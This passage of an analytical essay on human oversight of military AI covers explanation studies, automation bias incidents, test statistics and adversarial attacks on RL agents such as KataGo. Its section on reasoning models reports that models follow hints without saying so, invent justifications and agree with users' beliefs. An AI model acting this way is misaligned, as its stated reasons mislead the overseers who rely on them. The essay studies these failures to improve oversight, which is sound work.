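An accurate explanation is of little use if the overseer misreads it. In *A Comparative User Evaluation of XRL Explanations using Goal Identification*, Towers, Du and colleagues (2025) trained four deep RL agents to play Ms. Pac-Man, rewarding one for eating dots, another for eating energy pills and ghosts, a third for surviving, and the fourth for losing lives as quickly as possible. They showed 100 people explanations of the agents' decisions and asked which of the four goals each agent was pursuing. Random guesses would be right 25% of the time.

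| Explanation | Correct answers |
|---|---:|
| Video of what the agent did in a similar situation during training | 53.0% |
| Description and chart of the rewards the agent expects over its next 40 steps | 34.9% |
| Description of the agent's next action in words | 28.7% |
| Saliency map | 22.5% |

People did better than guessing on all four goals only with the video. With saliency maps, the most common answer was wrong for every goal, and people most often thought the agent trying to die was trying to eat dots. This comes close to the error an overseer most needs to catch, a system pursuing something its users don't want.

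People were also bad at judging how much they had understood. Of those who felt very confident after reading a description of the next action, 21% were right, a smaller share than among those who felt unsure. The participants were paid volunteers who typically spent 14 minutes on the survey, so trained officers might do better.

Other studies give more encouraging results. Zhang and colleagues asked eight experienced strategy-game players to predict what would happen next in a game played by a trained agent. All eight answers were correct when the players had the causal graphs, compared with four of eight when they had scores for the importance of each feature and could look back at earlier moves. The result rests on only 16 answers, and the researchers present it as exploratory. *Explaining Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Policies* (2025) tested 21 people on the behaviour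 of teams of RL agents. They did significantly better with its explanations than with an older method on questions about what the agents would do, when they would do it and why they would not do something else.

Explanations can also please people without informing them. *Beyond Satisfaction* (2025) compared three groups, which received useful explanations, "placebic" ones that sound like explanations but contain no useful information, or none. Useful explanations led to the smallest errors, an average of 2.52 per selection, compared with 2.87 for no explanation and 3.05 for placebic ones. But the groups' satisfaction with their practice session did not differ significantly. *Not All Explanations are Created Equal* (2025) concludes that placebic explanations might score as highly as useful ones in a study that relied only on questionnaires. It is unclear whether the agents in these two studies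 were trained by reinforcement learning, but the findings are about how people respond to explanations. An army that chose its explanation software by asking officers whether they liked it could easily buy the wrong software, and might make automation bias worse.

### When a model explains itself

Many language models write out their reasoning before they answer, which seems to avoid the problem. Developers train the latest "reasoning models" to do this with reinforcement learning, usually by rewarding correct answers. Researchers call the written reasoning faithful if it reflects what produced the answer.

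A common test is to add a hint to the question, such as a remark that a professor favours a particular answer. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) reviews experiments in which models often followed the hint without mentioning it in their reasoning. Some models also keep writing long after they have reached an answer. *Opening the Black Box* (2026), a survey, describes models that invent a derivation to support a hinted answer, and others that correct a mistake internally but leave it in the written steps. Models also tend to agree with what a user believes and then justify that belief.

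Suppose an officer tells a planning assistant that she favours the northern road, and it recommends that road, citing the terrain. She checks the terrain and finds that everything the assistant said about it is true. If the assistant would have recommended whichever road she favoured, her check would have missed the main reason for the recommendation, which was her own preference.

Some evidence is more encouraging. Reasoning tends to be more faithful when the model needs the written steps to reach the answer, so it is probably more useful to an overseer on difficult problems than on easy ones. *Lie to Me* (2026) describes an earlier comparison in which three reasoning models, including DeepSeek-R1, were substantially more faithful than models not trained to reason, although the comparison covered only one type of hint. A model can also appear faithful while omitting a key factor, which a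 monitor may then miss. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) disputes the hint test, arguing that reasoning can be faithful without mentioning the hint.

Part of the problem is that if developers reward only the answer, nothing in training requires an agent's written reasons to be its real ones. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) points out that training text to accompany a process does not make it a report on that process. A general whose planning model writes out its reasons may therefore know less about the real ones than researchers know about those of a Sokoban agent that produces no text.

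### How much explanation an overseer needs

*Objective Metrics for Human-Subjects Evaluation in Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2025) proposes testing explanations by whether people can use them to predict an agent's next action, its goal for the next few actions or its overall goal. Predicting the next action is most useful to an officer on the loop, while an officer in the loop gains more from knowing the purpose of the proposed action and what the agent will do afterwards.

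An overseer may need only one fact to detect an error. The duty officer in the network example could reject the agent's choice once she saw the figure of six in ten. An incomplete explanation can be enough to reveal an error, and even an inaccurate one can help if it leads the overseer to check the right thing. But she can't rely on such explanations to show her every error.

Justifying the act to other people requires more. If a plan is sound, an officer can defend it with her own reasons, even if the software selected it for different ones. But a court or a bereaved family may ask why the system picked one building over the one next to it, and then she needs an account of what caused that choice. A surrogate that matches the agent in 78% of situations or a language model's written reasoning might give her a false answer. For this purpose, a convincing but inaccurate explanation is probably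 worse than none, because it could end an inquiry that ought to continue.

The claim that an agent's reasons are strictly incommensurable with human ones, so that no amount of study could explain them, looks wrong for the agents researchers have examined most closely. Human concepts appear in a network that never saw a human game, grandmasters can learn some of the ideas it developed itself, and researchers can read and rewrite another agent's plan. The claim might still hold for what remains unexplained, such as the Sokoban agent's 21 unlabelled channels. It is hard to see what experiment could establish that, because an explanation may exist even if nobody has found it.

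The claim that trained agents are opaque in the ordinary sense holds up much better, and that is enough to cause most of the trouble Dwyer expects when a person has to approve an action quickly. Specialists needed long research projects to produce the best explanations, and those covered small, closed games. If the policy were frozen, engineers could do some of this work before deployment and give officers a display of the agent's plan and a list of its known weaknesses. If the policy kept learning in the field, the engineers would have to keep checking that the display still matched what the agent was doing.

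## What a human veto achieves in practice

Suppose planning software makes 1,000 recommendations, of which 50 are bad. One reviewer rejects 80% of the bad recommendations and 10% of the good ones. She accepts 10 bad and 855 good ones, so about 1.2% of the recommendations she accepts are bad, compared with 5% of those the software made. Another reviewer can't tell good from bad and rejects 10% of each. He accepts 45 bad and 855 good ones, so the share stays at 5%. An inspector who only counted rejections would find 135 for her and 100 for him, and might conclude that both were filtering out bad recommendations.

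If a reviewer rejects a fraction h of the bad recommendations and a fraction f of the good ones, the ratio of bad to good among those accepted changes by a factor of

(1 − h) / (1 − f)

The factor is 0.2/0.9, or about 0.22, for the first reviewer and exactly 1 for the second. A reviewer who rejects good recommendations at a higher rate than bad ones has a factor above 1 and makes the mix worse. A veto therefore improves the mix only to the extent that the reviewer can tell good recommendations from bad ones. Rejecting more recommendations of both kinds reduces the number of bad actions only because the army acts less.

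A reviewer with no better information might reject whatever looks surprising. If 40 of the 1,000 recommendations are surprising and all 40 are bad, rejecting them cuts the share of bad recommendations from 5.0% to 1.0% (10 of the remaining 960). If all 40 are good, rejecting them raises the share to 5.2%, and the army loses the unpredictable brilliance that Simpson describes.

### Experiments with right and wrong advice

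Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, tested how people respond to military advice that may be wrong. They asked 9,000 adults in nine countries to identify pictured aircraft as friendly or enemy. Participants had seven or ten seconds for each picture of a partly hidden aircraft. After most answers, they received a recommendation, supposedly from an AI algorithm or a human analyst, and could change their answer. The experimenters decided at random whether the recommendation was right, so the results concern people's reactions to the label "AI", not to any real system, including those trained by reinforcement learning.

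The estimated chance of changing an answer after AI advice was 20% for people with the least background in AI, 25% for those with a moderate background and 16% for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn conclude that a little knowledge makes people overconfident in AI. But these figures include people who changed their answers after good advice, so they measure reliance on the machine rather than the ability to tell good advice from bad. Participants had also correctly identified an average of only 2.65 of five practice aircraft, with no time limit. That is barely better than tossing a coin, so many of them had little basis for judging the advice.

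*What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) repeated the experiment with 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, and compared them with 702 people of similar age and education from the original survey. In the easier rounds, where the picture showed enough to check the advice, cadets followed wrong AI advice in 3.9% of rounds and the public in 9.0%. These are percentages of all rounds with AI advice, including those where the advice was right. When the advice was wrong, the estimated chance of following it was 8.3% for cadets and 18.2% for the public, so h in the calculation was about 92% for cadets and 82% for the public.

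The cadets' f is much harder to estimate. The study reports that cadets rejected correct advice in 44.4% of rounds and the public in 45.1%, and it says these figures count only advice that contradicted a participant's first answer. But the 236 cadets played 1,180 easy rounds, about 44% of them with AI advice, which makes roughly 520, and the analysis covers 516. It therefore seems to include rounds in which the advice matched the first answer, and a cadet who kept a correct answer in those rounds was not rejecting the advice.

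The lower error rate among cadets is encouraging, and it remained after the researchers adjusted for the cadets' better results in practice. But it is limited evidence about military approval, because participants committed to their own answer before they saw the machine's. An officer who approves targets often sees the recommendation first and may never form an independent view.

The harder rounds are more like approving an unexplained deep RL plan, because one of the three features that identified the aircraft was completely hidden and nobody could check the advice by looking. The researchers reasonably left these rounds out of their analysis of automation bias because they wanted to know whether people would ignore evidence in front of them. The experiment therefore measures deference only where people can check the advice.

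A more accurate machine can also make its reviewer worse at catching errors. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera, which found that people make more errors of automation bias when a machine is consistently accurate than when its accuracy varies. If the planning software improved until only 10 of its 1,000 recommendations were bad, a fifth as many as before, the first reviewer would rarely see an error. If that led her to reject 10% of the bad ones instead of 80%, the army would carry out nine bad recommendations, compared with ten before.

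### Seconds to decide

Some weapons leave too little time for any of this. Phalanx is a radar-guided gun that defends ships against missiles, and C-RAM is its land-based descendant. A missile flying at 300 metres a second, a little below the speed of sound, covers three kilometres in ten seconds. The gun has to detect, track and hit it in that time, and any human decision has to fit into what is left. A C-RAM crew can hold fire for a reason they already know, such as a friendly helicopter due to land, but they can hardly investigate a new track. Simpson's case of 1,000 targets in five seconds is more extreme, with five milliseconds for each target.

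ARI, an American policy group, reports in *Hands on the Trigger* (2026) that Phalanx, like the Navy's Aegis system and the Army's Patriot, can select and engage targets without a human under defined conditions. All three rely on conventional automation that predates deep RL. ARI argues that once the military fields a system, the conditions for meaningful oversight are largely fixed. This seems right for Phalanx and C-RAM, because a better explanation of the gun's choices wouldn't help a person who has no time to read it.

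During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, Patriot batteries shot down a British Tornado and a US Navy F-18, killing three people. Hawley (2017), in *Patriot Wars*, counts these as two of Patriot's 11 engagements. Hawley, an Army psychologist, had worked on the system since the late 1970s and had warned in a 1992 paper about how the Army was using it.

In Patriot's semi-automatic mode, the operator is in the loop, while in its automatic mode, the system fires unless someone stops it. Engineers adapted the automatic mode from Safeguard, a 1970s system for shooting down nuclear missiles at the edge of space. Patriot worked lower down, in crowded airspace where the radar picture was more ambiguous and misidentification was more likely.

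Patriot classified the Tornado as an anti-radiation missile, a type that homes in on radar, and the rules allowed the crew to engage it in self-defence. Commanders then had the batteries keep their launchers on standby to allow a "second look" before any further shot. Later, radar interference produced a false track of a ballistic missile. The battalion's tactical director ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready", intending only to prepare. But the batteries were still in automatic mode, and the first available launcher fired. The interceptor had no ballistic missile to hit, and its seeker picked up the F-18.

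Commanders had added a human veto, and the director gave it up without realising. The director had misunderstood something that any engineer could have explained in a sentence, as was also the case with the steering on the John S. McCain.

The crews also deferred to the machine. *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024) reports that in some of the 2003 incidents Patriot was in semi-automatic mode and a person confirmed a target the system had misidentified. Army guidance favoured the automatic mode, training relied on rote drills, and success in the 1991 Gulf War had given crews confidence in the system. A general later asked Hawley's laboratory how to keep crews vigilant through "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". Hawley doubts that any training can reliably do this.

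*Machine Failing* (Ding, 2024) puts more weight on how the military buys and develops software. In an earlier Patriot failure, the computer tracked missiles less precisely the longer it ran without a restart, an error no operator could have corrected by being more sceptical. Specialists had already written a patch, but nobody made it a priority because they didn't expect crews to leave the computer running for so long.

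After the second shootdown, the Air Force required specific authorisation for every Patriot shot. Hawley says ballistic missiles often arrive too quickly for this, so the rule effectively removed Patriot from combat. The veto could prevent another friendly shootdown, but only by making the reviewer's f close to 100% for the targets Patriot was best at hitting.

Keeping people sceptical of the machine also has risks. Kahn and colleagues describe in the same 2024 paper how the Navy trained Aegis crews to rely more on their own judgement. In 1988 the Aegis system on the cruiser Vincennes correctly showed an Iranian airliner climbing. The crew, who were also fighting Iranian boats, reported it as a descending military aircraft and shot it down, killing nearly 300 people.

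More time may not be enough either. In December 2024 the US cruiser Gettysburg shot down an American jet after someone misidentified a friendly aircraft as an anti-ship missile. Air Force Times' *Five minutes of chaos* reports that a call of "Stop shooting at us" came over the radio, but the officer in charge of the watch gave no order to cease fire for almost five minutes after the first report of an engagement. A C-RAM crew has far less time than that. The investigation blamed people's failure to act on what they heard, and there is no sign that a learned policy was involved.

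### Correcting a deep RL agent

The most relevant favourable evidence comes from a simulation in which drones defend a restricted area against enemy drones. Arabneydi, Islam and colleagues (2025), in *A Systematic Approach to Design Real-World Human-in-the-Loop Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained the defenders with deep RL and added expert advice about what to do. With advice 10% of the time, the agent learned faster and won more often than without it. With advice 20% of the time, results were better still and more consistent. With advice 100% of the time, the agent only imitated its adviser and did poorly in testing.

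The "human" advice in training came from two computer models, a hand-written algorithm and an agent trained earlier. The experiment shows that outside guidance can improve a deep RL agent, but it doesn't measure how good real officers would be at giving it. Advice during training also differs from a veto because it changes what the agent learns to do, while a veto only blocks an action the agent has already chosen.

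A real person took part in later testing. In one test, three enemy drones attacked five defenders, and the two attackers closest to the restricted area were decoys. The trained agent, which had never seen this kind of attack, chased the decoys, and the third drone got through. When a human operator could take over some of the defenders, the defenders stopped the attack.

This is a case of a person correcting a deep RL system under distribution shift, a difference between the conditions a system was trained in and those it meets in use. However, the failure probably came from a fixed rule rather than the learned part of the system. To keep the design simple, the researchers used deep RL only for the flying and a fixed rule to send each defender after the closest enemy. An attack with decoys in front defeats that rule. The operator only had to notice that the defenders were chasing the wrong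 drones, which didn't require understanding the neural network. The example also involves only one expert and one scenario.

This test suggests that a veto or takeover can work with deep RL when, as here, the operator can see the whole situation, the error is visible in the defenders' movements, and there is time to redirect them. In another test, 50 defenders beat 100 attackers, which Arabneydi and colleagues say no human operator could have done in real time. A person who insisted on approving each move would probably have lost the area.

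### The war with Iran

The issue became publicly debated in 2026. On 16 September, witnesses told Congress that human approval might not be enough to ensure control over AI-enabled decisions (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*). Two days later, CNN published an example.

Lillis and Cohen (2026), in *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report*, describe a false intelligence report that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying components of a nuclear weapons programme. The report circulated in the US military that spring, during the war with Iran, and American forces prepared to intercept and board the ship. The Straits Times' *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship* (2026) notes that CNN's account rests on four anonymous sources. One of them believed the incident "almost started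 a war".

According to Geo News' *AI-generated false intelligence nearly triggered US operation against Chinese ship* (2026), an analyst had used a chatbot to assess intelligence about the ship's cargo, and officials found the error shortly before the planned operation, when military planes were already in the air. Keating (2026), in *Human oversight won't solve AI warfare's risks*, notes that outsiders don't know exactly how the analyst used AI or how officials discovered the mistake. The chatbot may have invented a fact, misread a document or supported something the analyst already suspected.

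Keating still calls the incident an apparent textbook case of automation bias. That is plausible but premature without evidence that the analyst ignored good reasons to doubt the answer. In the same article, Jacquelyn Schneider, a researcher and former Air Force intelligence officer, is more cautious. She says there have always been intelligence officers who didn't question where their data came from, and that AI makes it easier to be confident while seeing less of the source.

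A human analyst wrote the false report, and the people who approved the operation relied on it. Somebody stopped the operation in time, which counts in favour of human review. But people can check what is on a ship against other intelligence, so this case is weak evidence that a person could stop a bad plan whose faults nobody could see.

The strike on the school in Minab went ahead, killing 120 children by one estimate and more than 150 people, mostly children, by another. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, which summarises a Los Angeles Times report, says investigators found two central failures: people missed an intelligence analyst's note identifying the building as a school, and the military's computer systems didn't share information with each other. The outdated data behind the target coordinates came from the Defense Intelligence Agency, according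 to Military Times.

Sources in *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026) blamed people. This fits the missed note about the school, but AI may still have affected how likely people were to miss it. The Maven Smart System, the Pentagon's main targeting software, combines image recognition and other machine learning with data from many sources. Kahn and colleagues (2026) report that an Army corps using Maven needed only 20 people to match a targeting cell that had needed more than 2,000 during the 2003 invasion of Iraq. With so few people handling each target, presumably fewer might remember such a note.

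One person reviewing all 1,000 of the first day's targets without a break would have had 86 seconds for each. The military had more than one reviewer but hasn't said how many, so the figure only shows why the number of staff matters. Palantir, which makes Maven, later changed the software to recheck the underlying intelligence before making a recommendation. This addresses the problem of old data directly, and is more promising than asking an officer to check the same wrong label more carefully.

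Rushed review is easy to blame for mistaken strikes, even without enough evidence. Early reports about Gaza said that Israeli operators had only seconds to decide on targets suggested by software called Lavender, which reportedly erred up to 10% of the time. Kahn and colleagues think that the claim about seconds was probably wrong and that the strikes reflected the level of confidence commanders had agreed to accept. If so, giving operators more time would have changed little, because their superiors had already decided how many errors to tolerate.

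None of these reports says that reinforcement learning trained a system to choose the targets, and the chatbots were general-purpose assistants.

| Case | Deep RL trained for combat? | Main reason human control failed or was needed |
|---|---|---|
| Vincennes, 1988 | No | Crew misread correct information under stress |
| Patriot and the Tornado, 2003 | No | Deference, with little time to check |
| Patriot and the F-18, 2003 | No | Misunderstanding of a launcher setting |
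| Gettysburg, 2024 | No sign of it | Slow response to a warning |
| Simulated decoy attack | Yes, for flying | Fixed rule for choosing targets |
| Minab, 2026 | None reported | Old data and a missed note, perhaps made worse by speed |
| Chinese ship, 2026 | No | Probably deference to a chatbot |

Perry World House's *The Myth of the Human-in-the-Loop and the Reality of Cognitive Offloading* argues that the main danger of military AI is people relying on it too much, not the technology itself. Several of these cases fit that view, and none involved a strategy that nobody could translate. But they are poor evidence against Dwyer, because armed forces have barely begun to use the systems he worried about.

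People also make such mistakes without AI. In *We Shot the Wrong People*, Ramos (2026) recalls leading a US Army Ranger platoon in Afghanistan in 2009. Radio intercepts, his snipers and his machine-gun team all indicated that the enemy was approaching. He authorised them to fire, but they engaged the wrong location and two Rangers were wounded. Ramos thinks software that flagged contradictions might have helped, but he still wants a person to make the lethal decision. His case shows that a reviewer can understand every piece of information and still have a poor h.

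An army could test its reviewers before relying on them. In an exercise, it could mix 50 recommendations it knows are bad with 950 good ones and count how many of each the reviewers reject. This would work well for outdated coordinates or misidentified aircraft, because the organisers would know the right answers. It would be much harder with surprising plans from a deep RL agent, since the organisers may not know which are bad. If they relied on a simulator to find out, they would mark down an officer for rejecting a plan that worked only because of a flaw in the simulator.

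## Relying on tested performance instead of understanding

If officers often cannot judge a trained agent's individual outputs, an army could rely instead on how well the agent has performed in tests. Wood (2026), the philosopher who compared opaque systems to combat dogs, defends a version of this idea in *Autonomous and AI-Enabled Systems*. Hua (2020), a lawyer, defends another in *Machine Learning Weapons and International Humanitarian Law*, published in a Georgetown University journal. Both hold that a commander needs good grounds to expect an acceptable result but does not need to know why the system produces it.

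### Control without supervision

Wood defends weapons with a human off the loop against the charge that nobody controls them. His argument runs roughly like this:

1. The law of war doesn't require a weapon to follow moral reasons or to adjust when the moral facts change. That is the job of the people who use it, because a weapon only executes a process.
2. People control a weapon if they know it well enough to foresee, within reason, what it will do, and can narrow the range of outcomes before they release it.
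3. A competent user can do this without watching the weapon afterwards, for example by using it only in conditions that suit it.
4. A remaining risk of a bad outcome doesn't remove control, since almost everything people do carries some risk.
5. A weapon can therefore be under meaningful human control even when nobody can stop it.

To support the fourth step, Wood describes a soldier who throws a grenade into a building from which enemies are firing. The soldier can't be sure that no civilians are inside or predict where each fragment will go, but still controls the grenade. Someone who fires a gun blindly into the air also controls it, even though this use is criminal. Control in this sense is a low standard, and an attack can meet it and still be illegal. Wood accepts that an opaque AI system might break the rule that attacks must distinguish soldiers from civilians, because its users may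 be unable to limit its effects. He also assumes that users act in good faith and excludes weapons that keep learning in the field.

The argument gives little support for using deep RL planners. Wood thinks decision-support software can weaken human control more than an autonomous weapon does, because whoever releases a weapon has to think through the engagement beforehand, while an officer who sees a recommendation before thinking the decision through may defer to it.

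Wood's main example is an anti-tank weapon that recognises targets by radar, sound and ground vibration, and it doesn't require reinforcement learning. It can tell a tank from a car but not from a bulldozer, so a responsible user keeps it away from building sites. This precaution works because the user knows the weapon can mistake a bulldozer for a tank. Users of a deep RL weapon would have to learn its weaknesses mostly from tests, so Wood's second step would depend on how well the tests reveal them.

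### When an override makes things worse

Hua starts from the duty to take "constant care" to spare civilians, set out in a 1977 addition to the Geneva Conventions. The duty requires whatever is feasible, and Hua finds it far from clear that it requires any minimum level of human control. A future weapon might process more intelligence than people can and find options they would dismiss. If human intervention then led to more civilian deaths, the duty would count against intervening.

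In Hua's example, a weapon plans to strike target X, which would kill ten civilians. A supervisor overrides it and strikes target Y, which looks more lawful because it resembles familiar cases, though some facts differ. In the article, Y kills fewer than ten people, which must be a slip, because the argument works only if Y kills more than X. Hua concludes that in such a case the law would require people to insulate the weapon from human control. A supervisor who regularly made such overrides would be worse than having no supervisor.

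This is a good argument against assuming that more human control is always better, but it can't show that any particular weapon should be free from override, because the example assumes which target is better. Hua wants a case-by-case analysis and adopts the legal writer Alan Schuller's test of whether people can reasonably predict that the weapon will comply with the law of war. Hua adds that designers should make compliance as likely as feasible, and expects this to add very little burden once a weapon already optimises for a goal. That seems optimistic, because the developers of the Army's simulated commander would first have to add civilians to the simulator and choose a penalty for killing them.

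Hua also describes reinforcement learning as a method in which a system keeps training in the environment where it operates. Some systems do this, which makes their test results harder to rely on, but Hua's main example, AlphaGo Zero, was trained beforehand.

### What a clean record establishes

Suppose a weapon has the same probability p of failing each time, and testers run n independent trials. The chance that they see no failures is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the highest failure rate that would still produce a clean record 5% of the time:

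(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ 3/n

The 3 appears because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3.

| Trials with no failures | Upper bound on the failure rate | Average failures in 10,000 uses at that rate |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 30 | 9.5% | 950 |
| 300 | 1% | 100 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 10 |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 1 |

The true rate may be much lower than the bound. A single failure in 3,000 trials would raise the bound from 0.1% to about 0.16%. Whether either figure is acceptable depends on what happens when the system fails and how often a human crew fails at the same job.

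Testing gives limited assurance about rare events. In the earlier example, even if the staff found that all 40 of the planner's surprising recommendations in exercises were good, the failure rate for surprising plans could still be about 7%.

The calculation also rests on three assumptions that are each hard to satisfy: that the trials are independent, that test conditions resemble those in use, and that testers can recognise a failure.

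If all 27 of the X-62A's autonomous intercepts had succeeded and were independent, the upper bound on the failure rate would be about 10%. But they took place over only eight flights, and intercepts on the same flight share the same weather and sensors. If each flight counted as only one trial, the bound would be 31%. Repeated tests with the same operators raise a similar problem. Hua recommends testing a weapon with different operators, because the outcome depends partly on how they react to it. A thousand runs with the same three officers would provide much less evidence about how a fourth would behave than about those three.

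A bad plan is much harder to recognise than a crash. If testers notice only one failure in ten, 3,000 trials with no observed failures are compatible with a failure rate of up to 1%, rather than 0.1%. For a planning agent, testers may have only the simulator's score to judge by.

Updates add a further difficulty because a retrained policy is a new policy. Strictly, the count of clean trials resets to zero unless testers can show that the old results still apply. Simmons-Edler, Lushenko and colleagues (2025), in *Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications*, point out that Directive 3000.09 calls for review after updates but doesn't define a "substantial" update or how often testers should re-examine a model that keeps learning. British guidance from 2024 goes further by proposing certification and outside audits, but it isn't binding and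 doesn't specify how to validate a system that adapts.

Like Wood and Hua, Simmons-Edler and colleagues would put real-world performance ahead of interpretability, which they consider poorly standardised for complex models. They want governments to develop shared standards that include stress tests in unfamiliar conditions, records of failures and monitoring after deployment. They criticise present rules for not specifying how much evidence of performance is enough.

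### Conditions the tests leave out

Simulated trials are cheap, so developers could run a million of them. If none failed, the upper bound on the failure rate would be 0.0003%, but it would apply only to the simulator. Developers can't use simulated trials to estimate what share of real engagements will be of a kind that the simulator doesn't contain. If that share is 2% and the weapon fails in half of those engagements, its failure rate in the field is at least 1%, however many simulated trials it has passed.

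Distribution shift can occur even in places that the training covered. Simmons-Edler and colleagues give the hypothetical example of an AI weapon whose developers train it on many kinds of terrain but validate it only in temperate parts of Europe. As they adjust it to do better in validation, it may get worse in the tropics, and they won't notice because they never test it there. The example could apply to any kind of machine learning.

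In deep RL, this problem can arise from the choice of training opponent. The Army's simulated commander trained against an enemy that followed a fixed script. *AgilePE* (2026), a study of drones that learn to chase and evade each other by reinforcement learning, notes that policies trained against scripted opponents often do poorly against unfamiliar strategies. A high score for the Army agent may therefore show mainly that it has learned to beat the script.

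It may not be possible to build a better simulator for large tasks. Bunch and colleagues, who assessed reinforcement learning for operational command, warn that larger tasks need more training data, possibly more than the Pentagon can supply. In the research literature, they found many proposed solutions to individual problems, but none that dealt with all the problems a broad military application would probably have. Models have improved a great deal since their 2024 assessment, but better models don't by themselves provide data about a war that hasn't happened.

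### An enemy who trains against the system

A failure rate measured in testing is an average over the situations the testers tried. In war, an enemy influences which situations come up and will look for the ones in which the system fails.

The clearest evidence comes from KataGo, an open-source Go program that learned by deep RL through self-play and is far stronger than any human. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained another program solely to beat a fixed copy of KataGo, using less than 14% of the computing power used to train KataGo. Their program won more than 97% of its games, even when KataGo searched deeply enough to be superhuman. It was weak enough for amateurs to beat, but it won by drawing KataGo into a kind of position that KataGo misjudged. The same approach worked against other leading Go programs, and human experts could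 learn to use it.

Before this, a tester could have run 3,000 games between KataGo and strong human players and found that KataGo almost never lost. The resulting bound on its loss rate would have been correct for those opponents but would not have helped predict the results against this opponent.

The weakness has been hard to repair. *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024) reports tests of three remedies. The first, which KataGo's developers had already adopted, was to add positions from the attack to the program's training. The original attacker then won no games, but after some retraining it won 92%. The second remedy was to alternate between training an attacker and training a defender for nine rounds. The last attacker beat the last defender in 90% of games, or in 42% when the defender searched much more deeply. The third was to build a program on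 a different type of neural network, which lost 78% of its games to a retrained attacker.

Tseng and colleagues found that defending against any attack that stayed the same took few resources. This is much less encouraging for developers of a weapon that faces an enemy air force, which adapts, than for developers of one that faces bad weather. It also means that a system can pass a fixed set of hostile tests and still be easy to beat.

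They suggested that training against a large, varied population of opponents might work better. The 2025 survey *Enhancing Security in Deep Reinforcement Learning* also says that competitive training can reduce a policy's dependence on the environment it trained in. Results from 2026 suggest that this helps but does not solve the problem. *Reinforcement Learning: From Algorithms to Foundation Models*, a different work from Murphy's, reports that population methods made agents in a two-player game harder to exploit than agents trained alone, but a new opponent trained against each finished agent still learned to win more than half the time.

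*When Actions Disappear* (2026) examined an enemy who removes some of an agent's options, as a real enemy might by destroying a bridge. It tested agents trained by self-play, mostly on simple forms of poker. Removing carefully chosen options had 2.2 times the effect of removing random ones in a game with 50 states, and 4.8 times in a game with 5,531. The agents didn't recover with more training. Tests that simulated only random breakdowns would have missed most of the danger.

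Dabholkar and colleagues found a related weakness in the Army's simulated commander. They supposed that an enemy had broken into the data feed and was changing the map image in ways too small for a person to notice. In most of their experiments, the agent's typical score fell steeply. The agent sent troops to areas with no enemy or moved them back and forth around one spot. Its aircraft, which were crucial to winning, finished the TigerClaw battle with an average of 2% of their health.

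Agents with less training were less affected by this interference, apparently because small changes in their input seldom changed their orders. They also scored lower on clean data, so an army that chose between the agents by those scores would have picked the one that was easier to sabotage.

These attackers had advantages that a real enemy might lack. The Go attackers could run KataGo's network on any position they liked, and the attacker in the Army experiment had a complete copy of the agent's network and access to its data. An army would try to prevent such access, but an enemy can capture a drone or watch a few hundred in action, and an attack may work on a system it wasn't designed for. The original Go attacker won 2.5% of its games against the program with the new type of network, which it had never played. Secrecy would probably delay an attack, which might be enough in a short war.

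Making a policy testable can also conflict with making it hard to exploit. Testers can study a frozen policy thoroughly, but so can an enemy who obtains it. Tseng and colleagues suggest defences that update a program while opponents are trying to exploit it. A weapon that did this in the field would be the kind Wood excludes, and its test results would soon be out of date.

Testers can look for weaknesses before an enemy does. *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025) describes a method that searches for situations in which an agent plays badly, without having to train a new opponent. Any serious test should include such a search. Any weakness it finds is real, but a search that finds none doesn't give a bound like 3/n, because nobody knows how hard the enemy will look. Testers could at least report how much computing power they used, so that a commander knows roughly how much a more thorough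 search would need.

This is a problem for Wood's claim that competent users know a system's limitations. In his example, an anti-tank crew avoids building sites because somebody discovered that the weapon confuses bulldozers with tanks. Nobody could have given KataGo's users a similar warning before the attack, even though the program was public and people had studied its games closely.

### Trusting soldiers on their records

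A natural reply is that armies already trust people based on their records, even though no sergeant has completed 3,000 independent trials of anything resembling combat. Enemies also study soldiers and exploit their habits, for example in ambushes. It therefore seems unfair to require more than a good record from a machine.

A frozen policy has some advantages over a soldier. Testers can put it through far more trials than any soldier could go through, and it doesn't get tired or frightened.

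But the sergeant's record is only a small part of why the commander trusts her. The commander also knows which mistakes people tend to make and which abilities go together. A sergeant who can read a map in a forest can almost certainly read one in a desert. Such inferences are much less reliable for deep RL agents. Wang and colleagues describe KataGo's failures as quite different from human mistakes, and amateurs easily learn to handle the positions that defeated it. A person who played Go at KataGo's level would not have that weakness, so a record of the same length would justify more confidence in a person.

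Soldiers also differ from one another, so a trick that fools one may not fool another, and the survivors will soon warn everyone else. A thousand drones with the same frozen policy all have the same weakness. They might complete 10,000 missions with almost no failures and then fail together once an enemy finds that weakness.

Tested performance is therefore a better basis for trust in some jobs than in others. A deep RL agent that steers a missile-defence interceptor has one task, its targets have known physical limits, and it is easy to see whether it hit. Even so, testers should expect decoys and keep looking for other ways an enemy could fool it. An agent that plans a whole campaign might be used in war only a handful of times in a decade, each time against an enemy who has studied the previous use.

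## Limits set before use on where, when and how a system may act

A commander who can't rely on a weapon's record can still limit what it is able to do. A drone with two missiles can't fire a third, and one with 20 minutes of fuel can't attack a town an hour's flight away. These limits hold even if nobody can predict which target the drone will choose, so they work as well on an unexplained deep RL policy as on a simple program.

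### Target, place and time

SIPRI, a peace research institute in Stockholm, and the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) jointly studied such limits. Their report, *Limits on Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (Boulanin, Davison and colleagues, 2020), starts from the fact that something in the surroundings triggers an autonomous weapon's attack, so the person who activates the weapon doesn't know exactly what it will strike, when or where. This is true of all autonomous weapons, whether or not they learn. The ICRC (2021) gave the same description in its official position.

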